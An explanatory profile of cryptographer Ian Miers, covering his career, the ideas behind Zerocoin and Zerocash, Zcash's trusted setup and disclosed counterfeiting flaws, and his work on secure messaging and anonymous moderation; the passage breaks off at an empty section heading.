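# Ian Miers: from Zerocash cryptography to language model watermarking at the University of Maryland

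## Career and the cryptographic ideas behind it

Ian Miers is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. He works in applied cryptography, which builds techniques for protecting information against an adversary into working systems. Miers co-wrote the papers on Zerocoin and Zerocash, two designs for private payments on a public ledger, and was a founding scientist of Zcash, the startup that turned Zerocash into a currency. His homepage also lists work on private smart contracts (programs that run on such a ledger), identity and moderation systems that protect privacy, and watermarks for detecting text written by language models. He came to watermarks late. An online bibliography, *Ian Miers*, lists at least 46 papers from 2012 to 2025, and only two of their titles mention language models. The first is "A Watermark for Large Language Models", which Miers wrote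 with five co-authors in 2023.

### From Johns Hopkins to Maryland

A short biography on the last page of Miers's doctoral thesis, *Decentralized Anonymous Payments* (2017), gives the early dates of his career. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Johns Hopkins University in 2010, worked for a year as a software engineer at Microsoft, and returned to Hopkins for two years as a research programmer in its Health and Medical Security Lab. He enrolled in the PhD programme in 2013. The Zerocoin paper appeared at a leading security conference that year, so work on it probably began while he was still a programmer.

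Miers's doctoral adviser was Matthew Green, a Hopkins cryptographer who also co-authored the Zerocash paper. That paper came out in 2014, when Miers was a doctoral student, according to the University of Maryland's *Ian Miers Receives Test of Time Award at IEEE Security Symposium*. In August 2017, Miers submitted his thesis on how to make payments over a public ledger without exposing who paid whom. It brings together Zerocoin, Zerocash and Bolt, a method for two parties to make many private payments while posting only two messages to the ledger.

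After his doctorate, Miers took a postdoctoral post at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. He held it by June 2019, when the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS, 2019) announced his appointment to a tenure-track position starting the next year. The University of Maryland's *5 New Professors join Computer Science Faculty* put the start between July 1 and 15, 2020, and FIN/SUM, a Tokyo conference where Miers spoke in September 2019, also gave July 2020. The university's *New Professors Join Computer Science Faculty* lists him among the autumn arrivals, along with Jonathan Katz, a cryptographer returning to Maryland from George Mason University who later co-authored the watermark paper.

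Miers is a core faculty member of the Maryland Cybersecurity Center and has a joint appointment in UMIACS. His undated profile on the center's site, *Miers, Ian*, lists him as an assistant professor. The profile may be out of date, but its title for him is consistent with the University of Maryland's *Department of Computer Science Announces 11 Faculty Promotions*, which does not include him in the most recent promotions, effective July 1, 2026.

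Descriptions of his role in the Zcash company differ slightly. Hacking, Distributed, a blog on computer systems and digital currencies, introduced him as the company's co-founder, and in his thesis he called himself "one of the founders". On his current homepage, he calls himself a "founding scientist" of both Zcash and Aleo, a later startup.

His most recent large grant is for research on programming tools for zero-knowledge proofs, which are explained below. The Maryland Cybersecurity Center's *Lampropoulos and Miers Receive NSF Funding for Privacy-Preserving Computing* (August 2025) reported a three-year award of nearly $600,000 from the National Science Foundation. Miers shares it with Leonidas Lampropoulos, a Maryland specialist in programming languages, and they are working with Ethan Cecchetti of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Developers currently build most systems for zero-knowledge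 proofs as one-off designs. The team wants to give developers languages and structures that make such proofs easier to write and reason about.

### Working backwards from a problem

The Maryland Cybersecurity Center describes Miers's method as "reasoning backwards from real world problems to design deployable cryptographic protocols" (rules for the messages that parties exchange). The university's 2019 hiring announcements contain nearly the same sentence, so it probably reflects how Miers and his employer present the work rather than an independent assessment, but the research does fit the description.

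Working backwards in cryptography means starting not with a new mathematical technique but with the conditions under which people will use a system, including the awkward ones, and treating whatever cannot change as a requirement. While at Cornell Tech, Miers gave a talk at the University of Maryland that began from the premise that attackers will eventually obtain the keys. With ordinary encryption, an attacker who has the key can read every message it protects. Miers proposed puncturable encryption, which lets a user alter a key after reading a message so that it no longer opens that message. In a similar talk at Georgia Tech, he followed Zcash from design through implementation to commercial deployment.

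The thesis follows the same pattern at greater length. It addresses a practical problem with Bitcoin, the first successful digital currency without a central authority, which is that it publishes every payment. Cryptographers already had a scheme for private digital money. In David Chaum's e-cash, a bank signs digital coins but cannot connect a coin's withdrawal to its spending, even if it conspires with the shopkeeper. But e-cash needs someone to hold the signing key, and Bitcoin has no bank. Encrypting the ledger does not work either, because the computers that maintain it need to read the entries to check them, and anyone may add a computer to the network and read them too.

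The remaining requirement is that strangers can check the ledger's entries without being able to read them. When the Zerocash paper won an award in 2024, Miers explained informally that the ledger's contents need privacy, but the system also needs "everyone to be able to verify there is no funny business". Four standard tools make both possible.

### Blockchains

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions that many computers keep in agreement with no central operator. Miers compares it to a physical bulletin board. Anyone in the room may pin up a message, and nobody may delete, reorder or overwrite one, except that the people in the room take down any message that breaks the rules. Suppose Alice pins up a note giving a particular dollar to Bob, and an hour later pins up another giving the same dollar to Carol. Everyone can see the earlier note, so they remove the later one without needing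 a bank.

Computers on the internet cannot directly observe what other computers do, so Bitcoin uses arithmetic to make changes to past payments detectable. It groups transactions into blocks, and each block includes a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short value that a fixed formula computes from data, and any change to the data gives a different hash. If someone alters an old payment, the hash of its block no longer matches the one recorded in the next block.

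Adding a block also takes work. A computer must find a number, the nonce, that satisfies

H(data ‖ nonce) < T

where H is the hash function, "data" is the content of the block, ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and T is a target. With a well-chosen H there is no method better than trial and error. In a toy version with hashes spread evenly from 0 to 999,999 and a target of 1,000, one guess in a thousand succeeds, while anybody can check a successful guess with a single calculation. Participants treat the longest valid chain as the true one, so a forger has to redo the work for the altered block and every later block, and overtake the honest computers that are meanwhile extending the chain. This protection depends on honest participants having a sufficient majority of the computing power. People first took "sufficient" to mean anything over half. Miers noted in 2017 that there was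 evidence against that figure and that the exact threshold was an open question.

Bitcoin is slow. According to the thesis, it took about ten minutes to create a block and an hour to confirm one fully, and could handle at most seven transactions a second, when Visa averaged nearly 4,500. It also exposes its users. They appear under pseudonyms, but anyone can download the whole transaction history and look for patterns that link the pseudonyms to each other and to real people. A firm that pays its staff and suppliers in bitcoin may therefore reveal its accounts to competitors. A coin with a suspicious past may also be harder to exchange than another of the same face value.

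### Commitments and encryption

A commitment is a value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Its maker can open it later to reveal the secret. Miers compares it to a sealed envelope whose contents nobody else can see and the person who sealed it cannot change.

A sealed-bid auction gives a small example. Alice wants to bid $70 without letting her rivals see the figure. She picks a long random number r, hashes "70" joined to r, and publishes the result. When bidding closes, she announces 70 and r, and everyone repeats the calculation to confirm that it gives the value she published. Without r, a rival could hash every whole-dollar bid up to $1,000 and see which one matched. To claim later that she had bid $90, Alice would need a second number that gives the same hash with 90 as r gave with 70, and such a number is infeasible to find if the hash function is good. Cryptographers call these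 two properties hiding and binding.

Encryption also conceals a value, but its purpose is to let someone with the right key read the message, and it need not bind the sender to anything. Take a cipher for single digits that adds a secret key digit to the message and keeps the last digit of the sum. An encrypted 5 could be message 2 with key 3, or message 4 with key 1, so an eavesdropper who sees the 5 learns nothing about the message. But the cipher fails as a commitment, because Alice could publish the 5 and decide afterwards which key to announce. A hash commitment can't be used to send a message, because no key turns it back into the secret.

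A private payment needs both a commitment and an encrypted message. In the full version of the bulletin-board example, Alice posts a commitment to a coin meant for Bob, along with an encrypted message containing the values he needs to claim the coin. Bob tries his key on each message on the board until one decrypts.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment reveals the secret, which is a problem when the secret must stay hidden. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving that a statement about the secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret.

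A standard classroom example uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Bob is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts both behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Bob has good reason to believe that the balls differ, though he still does not know which one is red.

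Bob is convinced because he chose the swaps himself. A video of the session would prove nothing to Carol, since Alice and Bob could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. This is a serious obstacle on a blockchain, where thousands of strangers have to check each payment and Alice cannot repeat the session with each of them. The usual remedy is a non-interactive proof, a single piece of data that Alice computes once and anyone can check later. A common method replaces Bob's choices with the output of a hash function applied to what Alice has already written down, so she cannot pick easy challenges.

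Such a proof lets Alice show that she can open one of the envelopes pinned to the bulletin board without revealing which one. The other people in the room learn that she has paid in a coin and is entitled to take one out, but not which payment was hers.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Anyone with the key and the input can compute the same output. Pseudorandom functions are the most direct link between the payment research and the language model watermark, which depends on choices that look random to a reader but that a detector with the key can reconstruct.

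Suppose Alice and Bob share a key and want a daily coin toss without speaking to each other. Each feeds the key and the date into the function and reads an even result as heads and an odd one as tails, so they always agree. An outsider who has seen a year of results can't predict tomorrow's better than by chance.

Real coin tosses would look the same to the outsider, but Bob could not reproduce them, so Alice would have to record every toss and send him the list. A pseudorandom function replaces the list with one short key, but its guarantee is weaker. Nobody can predict real tosses, however powerful their computer, whereas someone with unlimited time could try every possible key until one fitted the results so far. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try in practice.

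The payment design in the thesis uses the fact that the output is repeatable. Every coin needs a serial number, which its owner reveals on spending it, so that the network can reject a second attempt to spend the same coin. If Alice chose the number for a coin she was giving to Bob, she would recognise it later and know when he spent it. If Bob drew a number at random, he could draw another the next day and spend the coin again. Miers and his co-authors therefore have Alice supply a random input, ρ, and have Bob compute the serial number from it with his own secret key:

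sn = PRF_key(ρ)

Alice knows ρ but not the key, so she cannot predict the number. Bob knows both, but the function gives him only one number for each coin.

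## Private payments: Zerocoin, Zerocash and Zcash

The pseudonyms on Bitcoin's public ledger give users little privacy. By 2013 researchers had traced the spending of 25,000 bitcoins allegedly stolen two years earlier. Users who wanted more privacy could turn to a mixing service, which pools many customers' coins and later pays each customer the same value in different coins. But the operator can keep the money and knows which coins went to whom. Larger pools hide coins better but take longer to fill, so a careful customer has to leave money with the operator for some time.

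Zerocoin is an extension to Bitcoin that acts as a mixing service without an operator. Ian Miers, Christina Garman, Matthew Green and Aviel Rubin designed it at Johns Hopkins (*Zerocoin*, 2013).

### How Zerocoin works

The design is easiest to follow by returning to Miers's bulletin board. Alice picks a random serial number S and a second random number r, and uses r to make a commitment C to S. She pins C and a dollar bill to the board. Other people do the same, until the board holds many commitments and an equal number of dollar bills.

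Later Alice comes back in disguise. She posts S and a zero-knowledge proof that she knows a number r that opens one of the commitments on the board to S. The proof does not reveal r or which commitment is hers. The others check the proof, make sure nobody has posted S before, and let her take any dollar from the board. She cannot spend the coin twice, because she would have to post the same S again.

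In the real system, Bitcoin's blockchain is the board and the network holds the money in escrow. Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic, replaces the disguise.

The hard part is proving that a commitment is somewhere on a long list. Alice could prove "mine is the first, or the second, or the third" and so on, but that proof would grow with the list. Miers and colleagues instead used an accumulator, a single number that stands for a whole set. Given public numbers u and N, and commitments c₁ to cₙ that are all prime numbers, the accumulator is

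A = u^(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Take a toy set of 3, 5 and 7, so that A is u¹⁰⁵ mod N. To show that 5 belongs to the set, Alice needs a "witness" that leaves out the 5, which is u²¹. Raising it to the fifth power gives A. For 11, which is not in the set, she would need an eleventh root of A, and cryptographers believe that nobody can find one without knowing the prime factors of N. In Zerocoin, Alice proves in zero knowledge that she has a witness for her commitment, and shows neither of them.

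A spender's anonymity depends on how many other coins could still be unspent. If people mint ten coins and spend all ten, and then one more coin is minted and spent, every observer can tell which coin it was because the first ten are already gone.

Zerocoin had other limits. All coins had the same value, so Alice could not pay an exact sum or get change. She also couldn't pay Bob in zerocoins. She had to turn her coin back into bitcoin, and the ledger showed the amount and the address that received it. The proofs were also too big for Bitcoin's limit of 10 kilobytes per transaction. In *Rational Zero* (2014), the same four researchers (Garman, Green and colleagues) put the size at 25 kilobytes and called it "nearly prohibitively large".

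In April 2018, after other developers had launched currencies based on the protocol, Tim Ruffing and colleagues showed that a flaw in it let an attacker destroy honest users' coins. Because users choose their own serial numbers, an attacker who saw Alice's S before the network recorded her payment could mint a coin with the same S and spend it first. The network would then reject Alice's coin as already spent.

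### What Zerocash changed

*Zerocash* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2014) replaced Zerocoin's purpose-built proof with a zk-SNARK, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". A designer writes the checks as a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and a prover then shows that she knows secret inputs that pass every check. The proof stays the same size however large the circuit is, and the time to verify it depends only on the length of the public statement. Zerocash could therefore put many more conditions into one proof than Zerocoin did, including conditions on hidden amounts.

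Ben-Sasson and colleagues reported that Zerocoin's proofs were larger than 45 kilobytes and took 450 milliseconds to verify. A Zerocash proof was 288 bytes, and a desktop computer verified it in 5.4 milliseconds. Their Zerocoin figure probably differs from the 25-kilobyte one because of different security settings, since the Zerocoin team had tested three.

Making the proof took about two minutes on one processor thread of the same desktop, one minute on eight threads, and nearly three minutes on a laptop. The payer also needed an 896-megabyte file called the proving key. Putting most of the work on the payer is sensible, because one person makes each proof and thousands of computers have to check it. To see whether the checking would delay new blocks, the team simulated a Bitcoin network of 1,000 nodes. Even when every payment used Zerocash, a node spent no more than about 80 milliseconds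 on average verifying a block, mainly because it had already checked most of the payments when they first arrived.

Zerocash also replaced the accumulator with a Merkle tree, which condenses a list by hashing it in pairs. With eight commitments, the first round gives four hashes, the second gives two, and the third gives one, called the root. Anyone who knows the root can confirm that a commitment is on the list using three other hashes, one for each round. Zerocash used 64 rounds, enough for 2⁶⁴ coins.

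### One payment from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice has a coin worth 10 units and owes Bob 7. Bob has published an address with two parts. One is a value, a_pk, that he computed from his secret key with a pseudorandom function. The other is a key for encrypting messages to him.

Alice creates two new coins, one worth 7 for Bob and one worth 3 for herself. For each coin she draws a random ρ, which will determine its serial number, and two more random numbers, r and s. She then makes one commitment inside another:

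k = COMM_r(a_pk ‖ ρ)

cm = COMM_s(v ‖ k)

COMM is the commitment function and v is the coin's value. The inner commitment fixes the owner and the serial number, and the outer one adds the value. Alice encrypts v, ρ, r and s for Bob.

Next she works out the serial number of her old coin from her own secret key and that coin's ρ. The standard transaction takes two old coins, so she adds a dummy coin worth zero. Finally she makes a zk-SNARK which proves that:

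- the commitments to the old coins are in the Merkle tree;
- she holds the secret keys that control those coins;
- she has computed their serial numbers correctly;
- the new commitments have the right form;
- the values balance, so that 10 + 0 = 7 + 3.

The ledger then contains the following:

| What the ledger records | What observers cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the two old coins | Which earlier commitments they belong to |
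| Commitments to the two new coins | Who owns the coins and how much each is worth |
| Two encrypted messages | What they contain and who can read them |
| The Merkle root and the proof | Any of the secrets behind the proof |

The transaction is 855 bytes. Other computers on the network verify the proof and reject the payment if either serial number appears in a past transaction. Alice can't invent a new serial number for her old coin, because its commitment fixes both her key and ρ.

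Bob's software scans new transactions for the coin, taking 1.6 milliseconds per transaction. Only Bob can spend the coin, because the proof needed to spend it requires his secret key. Alice will not recognise the coin's serial number when he spends it.

Zerocash hides only what is on the ledger. Someone watching the network may still see the internet address a payment came from, so Ben-Sasson and colleagues advised users to connect through Tor or a similar service. Amounts are also public when money moves between ordinary bitcoin and the private system.

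### From the paper to Zcash

Zerocash combined the work of two groups. Miers, Garman and Green had worked on Zerocoin at Johns Hopkins. Eli Ben-Sasson of the Technion, Alessandro Chiesa and Madars Virza of MIT, and Eran Tromer of Tel Aviv University had built the zk-SNARK software that Zerocash used. In a May 2013 talk, Ben-Sasson had also suggested using zk-SNARKs with Bitcoin. George Danezis and colleagues had a similar idea at about the same time. They used zk-SNARKs to shrink Zerocoin's proofs but kept its fixed-value coins.

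Miers is listed first on the Zerocoin paper, out of alphabetical order. This is a small clue to his share of the work, since the first author in a non-alphabetical list usually did the most. The Zerocash paper lists its authors alphabetically, as is common in cryptography, so his position there doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

The Zerocash team did not expect Bitcoin to adopt the design and recommended a separate currency. Ben-Sasson and colleagues later announced on the project's website that Zcash would be that currency. A company led by Zooko Wilcox, a computer security specialist, raised more than $3 million and developed Zcash from Bitcoin's code. The network launched on October 28, 2016. Privacy was optional, because Zcash has both "transparent" addresses, which work like Bitcoin's, and "shielded" ones, which use zero-knowledge proofs. But people who move money between the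 two leave patterns, which George Kappos and colleagues used in 2018 to narrow down who might be behind shielded payments.

Miers is best described as a "founding scientist". He was one of seven academics who had designed the protocol that the company built, and Wilcox ran the company. Some accounts call Miers a co-founder, and journalists have also called Chiesa one. The term is fair if it means that they took part from the start.

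The Zerocash paper won a Test of Time award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. The award honours papers from 10 to 12 years earlier that have had a lasting effect on the field. Nicolas Christin, the award committee's chair, told UMIACS that the committee had noted the paper's continuing influence on cryptocurrency research, where others still cite it extensively and have built on it. Other payment systems, including Tornado Cash and Railgun, have used its techniques. Miers credited the paper with a "whole landslide" of later papers and products that use zk-SNARKs.

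### The trusted setup

The main objection to Zerocash was that its zk-SNARK needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters once from secret inputs and must then destroy those inputs. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

The proof turns the prover's claim into an equation between two polynomials, which are formulas such as 2x and x + 7. The two sides are equal for every x if the claim is true, but at only a few values if it is false, so checking a single random x will almost certainly expose a cheat who does not know x in advance. The people who run the setup choose x and publish it in a disguised form that others can calculate with but cannot read. A cheat who learned that x was 7 could pass off 2x and x + 7 as the same polynomial, because both equal 14 there. In Zcash, that person could "prove" a payment from a coin that never existed.

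A leak would allow counterfeiting, which privacy makes hard to spot, but it would not expose anyone's payments. Ben-Sasson and colleagues pointed out that anonymity would survive even if a spy agency had corrupted the setup. Zerocoin was similarly vulnerable to counterfeiting, since anyone who knew the prime factors of N could fake membership of the accumulator. Its designers proposed destroying the factors immediately or using a known method to generate an N whose factors nobody ever learns.

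For Zcash's launch, the company divided the setup among six people in different places. Each contributed part of the secret and then destroyed the computer they had used. A forger would have needed all six parts, so the setup was safe as long as one participant was honest and careful. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, revealed in 2022 that he had taken part under a false name. The ceremony greatly reduced the risk, but later users still had to trust that the six had not all cheated or made mistakes.

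Miers worked on this problem with Jens Groth, Markulf Kohlweiss, Mary Maller and Sarah Meiklejohn. Their 2018 paper, *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs*, describes a setup that new people can join at any time to update the public parameters, known as the common reference string. If the string contains disguised versions of x, x² and x³, a newcomer can pick a secret y and multiply the hidden values by y, y² and y³ respectively. The result is a string for xy, a value that neither contributor can work out alone. A user who distrusts all the earlier contributors can add her own secret and then destroy it.

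The string is also universal, meaning it works for any circuit up to a certain size, whereas earlier designs needed a new setup whenever the circuit changed. However, its length grows with the square of the circuit's size. The five researchers also proved that this kind of updating cannot work for zk-SNARKs whose strings have a particular circuit's secret polynomials built in. Their method still needs at least one honest contributor, but that can now be anyone.

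Zcash dropped the trusted setup for new private coins. In 2019 Sean Bowe, a researcher at the company, discovered Halo, a technique that doesn't need one. A successor, Halo 2, is the basis of Orchard, a shielded pool (a set of private coins that share one proof system) that opened in May 2022. Orchard was the first Zcash pool with no trusted setup, according to MyToken's *Zcash Founder Discloses Critical Orchard Forgery Flaw Fixed by Emergency Hard Fork*.

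### Counterfeiting flaws

Zcash had a flaw that destroying the secrets did not fix. On March 1, 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the Zcash company, noticed a mathematical mistake while preparing a conference talk (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). The mistake was in a paper that Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza had written without Miers, and Zcash's original zk-SNARK was based on that paper.

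The setup procedure in that paper produced some unnecessary values. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in a database of software flaws, a cheat could use them to get past one of the verifier's checks and turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. The transcript of the launch ceremony contained these values, so anyone who had it could have made counterfeit coins, as The Block's *Zcash Company discloses fixes to counterfeit vulnerability on the Zcash network* (2019) explained, even if all six participants had done their jobs perfectly.

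SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that only four people knew of the flaw until an upgrade called Sapling fixed it on October 28, 2018. The company disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It had seen no evidence of counterfeiting, and argued that few people had the expertise to find the mistake. MIT Technology Review's *A cryptocurrency company’s covert bug fix has confusing legal implications* noted that expert cryptographers had missed it for years. But the company acknowledged that an attacker could have created fake coins without detection.

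Zcash had a similar scare in 2026. By then many of its engineers had left the original company over a governance dispute and formed the Zcash Open Development Lab, according to Value the Markets' *Prompt Response to Critical Zcash Vulnerability Prevents Losses*. On May 29, Taylor Hornby, a security engineer at another development group, Shielded Labs, found a counterfeiting flaw in Orchard with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, explained that the circuit had failed to constrain one of the prover's values, so a cheat could feed false numbers into a multiplication and still pass the check. On a private test network, Hornby used the flaw to create unlimited fake coins. Removing the trusted setup had eliminated one way to forge coins, but this error in the circuit had made forgery possible since Orchard opened.

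Developers disabled Orchard payments on June 2 and restored them with a corrected circuit on June 3, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*. Other Zcash payments continued throughout.

It is uncertain whether anyone exploited the flaw earlier. The Zcash Foundation, a non-profit that supports the currency, said that the "turnstile" had confirmed the total supply. The turnstile is a public count of the money that enters and leaves each pool, and the network blocks withdrawals that exceed deposits. But the turnstile cannot detect counterfeit coins while they remain inside a pool. If users had put 100 coins into Orchard and an attacker had made 20 more there, the count would still be 100. The extra coins would be detected only when people tried to withdraw more than 100.

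Wilcox and colleagues think earlier counterfeiting is unlikely, because the flaw had escaped experts for years and few people could match Hornby's skills and tools. They have an interest in that conclusion, though they also say users should not have to rely on it. Hornby found the flaw a day after Anthropic released Opus 4.8, so attackers had little time to find it before him with the same model, but someone using an older model might have done so.

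Shielded Labs has proposed moving all Orchard coins through the turnstile into a new pool, which would cap the number that could leave Orchard. One user on the Zcash forum replied that a counterfeiter could move first. The total supply would still be correct, but the last honest owners to move would be unable to withdraw their coins.

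## Private contracts, messaging and anonymous moderation

Zcash requires each payer to prove that her payment follows the rules, so the rules can be enforced even though nobody else can read the payment. Much of Miers's other research is also about how to enforce rules on people whose identity or data is hidden, in programs on a ledger, encrypted messaging and anonymous forums.

Two of the projects extend private payments. In Bolt (2017), a customer and a merchant use the ledger only to lock up money at the start and to settle at the end. For each payment in between, the customer proves in zero knowledge that she can afford it, so the merchant cannot link it to her earlier ones. Zexe (2020) replaces the fixed rules of a payment with rules that users program themselves, and it hides which program a user ran, according to *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg et al., 2025), a paper on moderation discussed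 below. Miers's biography on the Cato Institute's website names him as a founding scientist of Zcash, Bolt Labs and Aleo, and describes all three as startups commercialising his work on private payments and smart contracts. His own homepage omitted Bolt Labs as of August 2026.

### Encrypted messaging

In 2016 Miers and four Johns Hopkins colleagues found a serious weakness in Apple's iMessage. *Dancing on the Lip of the Volcano* (Garman, Green and colleagues, 2016) showed that a sophisticated attacker who obtained certain encrypted messages could decrypt them later. iMessage did not firmly tie a message's encrypted contents to its original sender, so an attacker could alter the contents without being able to read them, send the result from her own account, and learn a little from how the recipient's phone reacted.

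The attack worked on photos and videos. It took about 260,000 invisible messages and more than 70 hours, according to *Attack of the Week* (2016), a post on Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering. The attacker also needed the encrypted message, which in practice probably meant breaking into Apple's servers or having the resources of a state.

Apple adopted a fix in iOS 9.3 that Miers had proposed. Each message includes an encrypted key that the attacker cannot alter, so phones now keep a list of recent keys and reject any that repeat. Green considered this a short-term measure. The team mainly recommended that Apple replace iMessage with a formally verified system, as Nextgov's *An Apple Security Flaw Left iMessages Vulnerable to Attack* (2016) reported.

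An encrypted messaging system has forward secrecy if someone who steals a recipient's key cannot use it to read past messages. Two people who are online together can get this by agreeing on a temporary key and deleting it afterwards, but email and text messages often arrive when the recipient is offline. The protocol that WhatsApp used had each user upload hundreds of temporary keys to a server, and an attacker could use up the supply. An earlier scheme by Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Jonathan Katz (later Miers's colleague at Maryland) let users update their keys at intervals so that the new keys could not decrypt older messages. After an update, however, the recipient could no longer read older messages that had not yet arrived.

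*Forward Secure Asynchronous Messaging from Puncturable Encryption*, by Green and Miers, lets a recipient puncture a secret key so that it can no longer decrypt a particular message. Every message carries a unique tag, and a key punctured at tag 57 still decrypts every message except the one with that tag. The recipient's public key stays the same, so senders do not need to do anything.

The method has two drawbacks. Decryption gets slower with each exception, and an attacker can intercept a message so that the recipient never receives or blocks it. Green and Miers therefore combined the exceptions with time periods. The recipient can block individual messages immediately, and her key later loses the ability to decrypt any message from that period, including those that never arrived. In *libforwardsec*, Miers (2015) announced a software library for the combined scheme. He recommended it only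 for the first message of a conversation, after which existing methods can take over.

### Reporting an abusive message

Good encryption also hides abuse from moderators. If Bob reports a threat from Alice, the moderator needs to know that Bob did not make it up.

Facebook's solution, message franking, requires the platform to know who sent each encrypted message, so it doesn't work when the platform can't see the sender, as can happen on Signal. Putting Alice's name inside the encrypted message doesn't help, because Charlie could put her name on a threat he wrote.

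If Alice signed each message with an ordinary digital signature, using her secret key, anyone could check with her public key that she wrote it. But Bob could then publish any private message from her, however innocent, and prove it was hers. Secure messaging apps try to avoid this by giving users deniability, meaning that a recipient cannot prove to others what the sender said.

*Asymmetric Message Franking* (2019), by Tyagi, Grubbs, Miers and two others, presents a signature that convinces only Bob and the moderator. It builds on an older type of signature that only one chosen person can check, in this case the moderator. On its own, that older type would let Alice send a threat with a worthless signature, since Bob could not tell that the moderator would reject it. The new scheme adds a proof, convincing only to Bob, that the moderator will accept the signature. Bob's app can discard any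 message that lacks this proof.

Anyone can make a fake signature that looks genuine to people without Bob's or the moderator's secret key, so outsiders learn nothing from the signature. Even if the moderator's key leaked, old messages would not become public evidence, because anyone with the key could make convincing fakes. The public therefore has to trust the moderator about who sent a message.

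A signature is smaller than 500 bytes and takes less than 10 milliseconds. Tyagi and colleagues tested the scheme on Twitter private messages, using software that scores text for toxicity as the moderator. Issa, Alhaddad and Varia later built a faster version in *Hecate*. In *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging*, Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian (2026) cut the moderator's computation to a sixth of the original. They also noted that earlier work had covered verifying reports but not enforcing the moderator's decision.

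### Penalising an anonymous user

With asymmetric message franking, the moderator learns who sent the message. Miers's more recent work lets a moderator punish someone without finding out who they are.

It builds on anonymous credentials, which are digital certificates that let people prove facts about themselves without revealing who they are. The most widely used standard is Privacy Pass, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses it to spare website visitors the puzzles meant to block bots, and Apple and Google use the same protocol under other names.

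Penalties are difficult because they usually come after the offence. The operator of an ordinary forum can ban a user by changing an entry in its database, but the operator of an anonymous forum does not know which entry to change. The user may also have logged off, and she has no reason to return to be penalised. Payments do not have this problem, because recipients want to find the coins sent to them.

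Earlier systems solved only part of the problem. In BLAC, each user proved that she had not written any of the posts on a blocklist, which took longer as the list grew. A successor, PEREA, checked only a user's most recent posts. It had to check the same number for everyone, so a forum had to choose between slow logins and strict limits on posting. Neither system could support features such as temporary bans or upvotes.

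*zk-promises* keeps each user's record on her own computer and forces her to update it. Maurice Shih, Michael Rosenberg, Hari Kailad and Miers, all at Maryland, illustrate it with a version of Wikipedia that accepts anonymous edits.

Suppose Alice has a Wikipedia account with a reputation score of 5, and editing requires a score above 3. Wikipedia holds only a commitment to her record. As with a Zerocash coin, Alice changes the record by posting a new commitment, revealing the old one's serial number and proving that the change follows the rules. She cannot raise her own score, and she cannot return to an earlier version of the record because its serial number is already public.

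When Alice submits an edit, she proves that her score is high enough and that she has not reached her daily limit. She also creates a ticket, which is a random-looking value that a moderator can use to send her a penalty. She adds the ticket to a list in her record and gives a copy to Wikipedia. (In the full design she makes two tickets, one for changing her score and one for banning her.)

That evening a moderator decides that the edit was vandalism and posts the edit's ticket on a public board, with an encrypted instruction to subtract 3 points. The moderator does not know whose ticket it is. Alice is offline, and her record has not changed yet.

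When she wants to edit again the next day, Wikipedia requires proof that she has recently checked every ticket on her list. For each one, she must prove either that it is not on the board or that she has applied the penalty. She can't leave out the bad ticket, because the commitment fixes the whole list. Her score therefore falls to 2, and she can no longer prove that it is above 3. If she had started with 10, she would still have 7 and could keep editing. Wikipedia would not know that the new edit came from the person it had just penalised.

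Only Wikipedia can use the tickets that Alice gives it, because using one requires signing with Wikipedia's secret key. Tickets also expire, which stops moderators from punishing old edits and keeps Alice's list short. Shih and colleagues suggest a limit of 24 hours, since editors on English Wikipedia make 90% of their reversals within five hours.

The team measured the time that Alice's computer would need, using a desktop with an eight-core processor:

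| Tickets the board can hold | Prove she may post | Check one ticket | Do both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 65,000 | 316 ms | 535 ms | 716 ms |
| About 67 million | 347 ms | 585 ms | 791 ms |
| About 4.3 billion | 372 ms | 638 ms | 829 ms |

The server verifies each proof in 2.8 milliseconds. Including connection handling, it can process 268 requests a second, compared with the average of 18 edits a second that Wikipedia receives across all languages. For English Wikipedia, the researchers assumed 239 edits a month per active editor, or about eight a day. Checking eight tickets at 585 milliseconds each would take Alice's computer less than five seconds a day.

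They based these figures on a board with room for 67 million tickets, although their own estimate for English Wikipedia is 114 million a year. The mistake makes little difference, since even the largest board in the table adds less than a tenth to the times. The notice accompanying *Artifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) warns that the prototype is "full of security vulnerabilities" and is only for testing performance.

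The design also has a privacy risk: Alice's computer stores her unexpired tickets, so anyone who seizes it can identify her recent posts. Shih and colleagues think this risk is unavoidable, because a user cannot answer for her posts if even her own computer has no record of them. They say anonymous reputation systems may be unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses.

### Shared credentials and group chats

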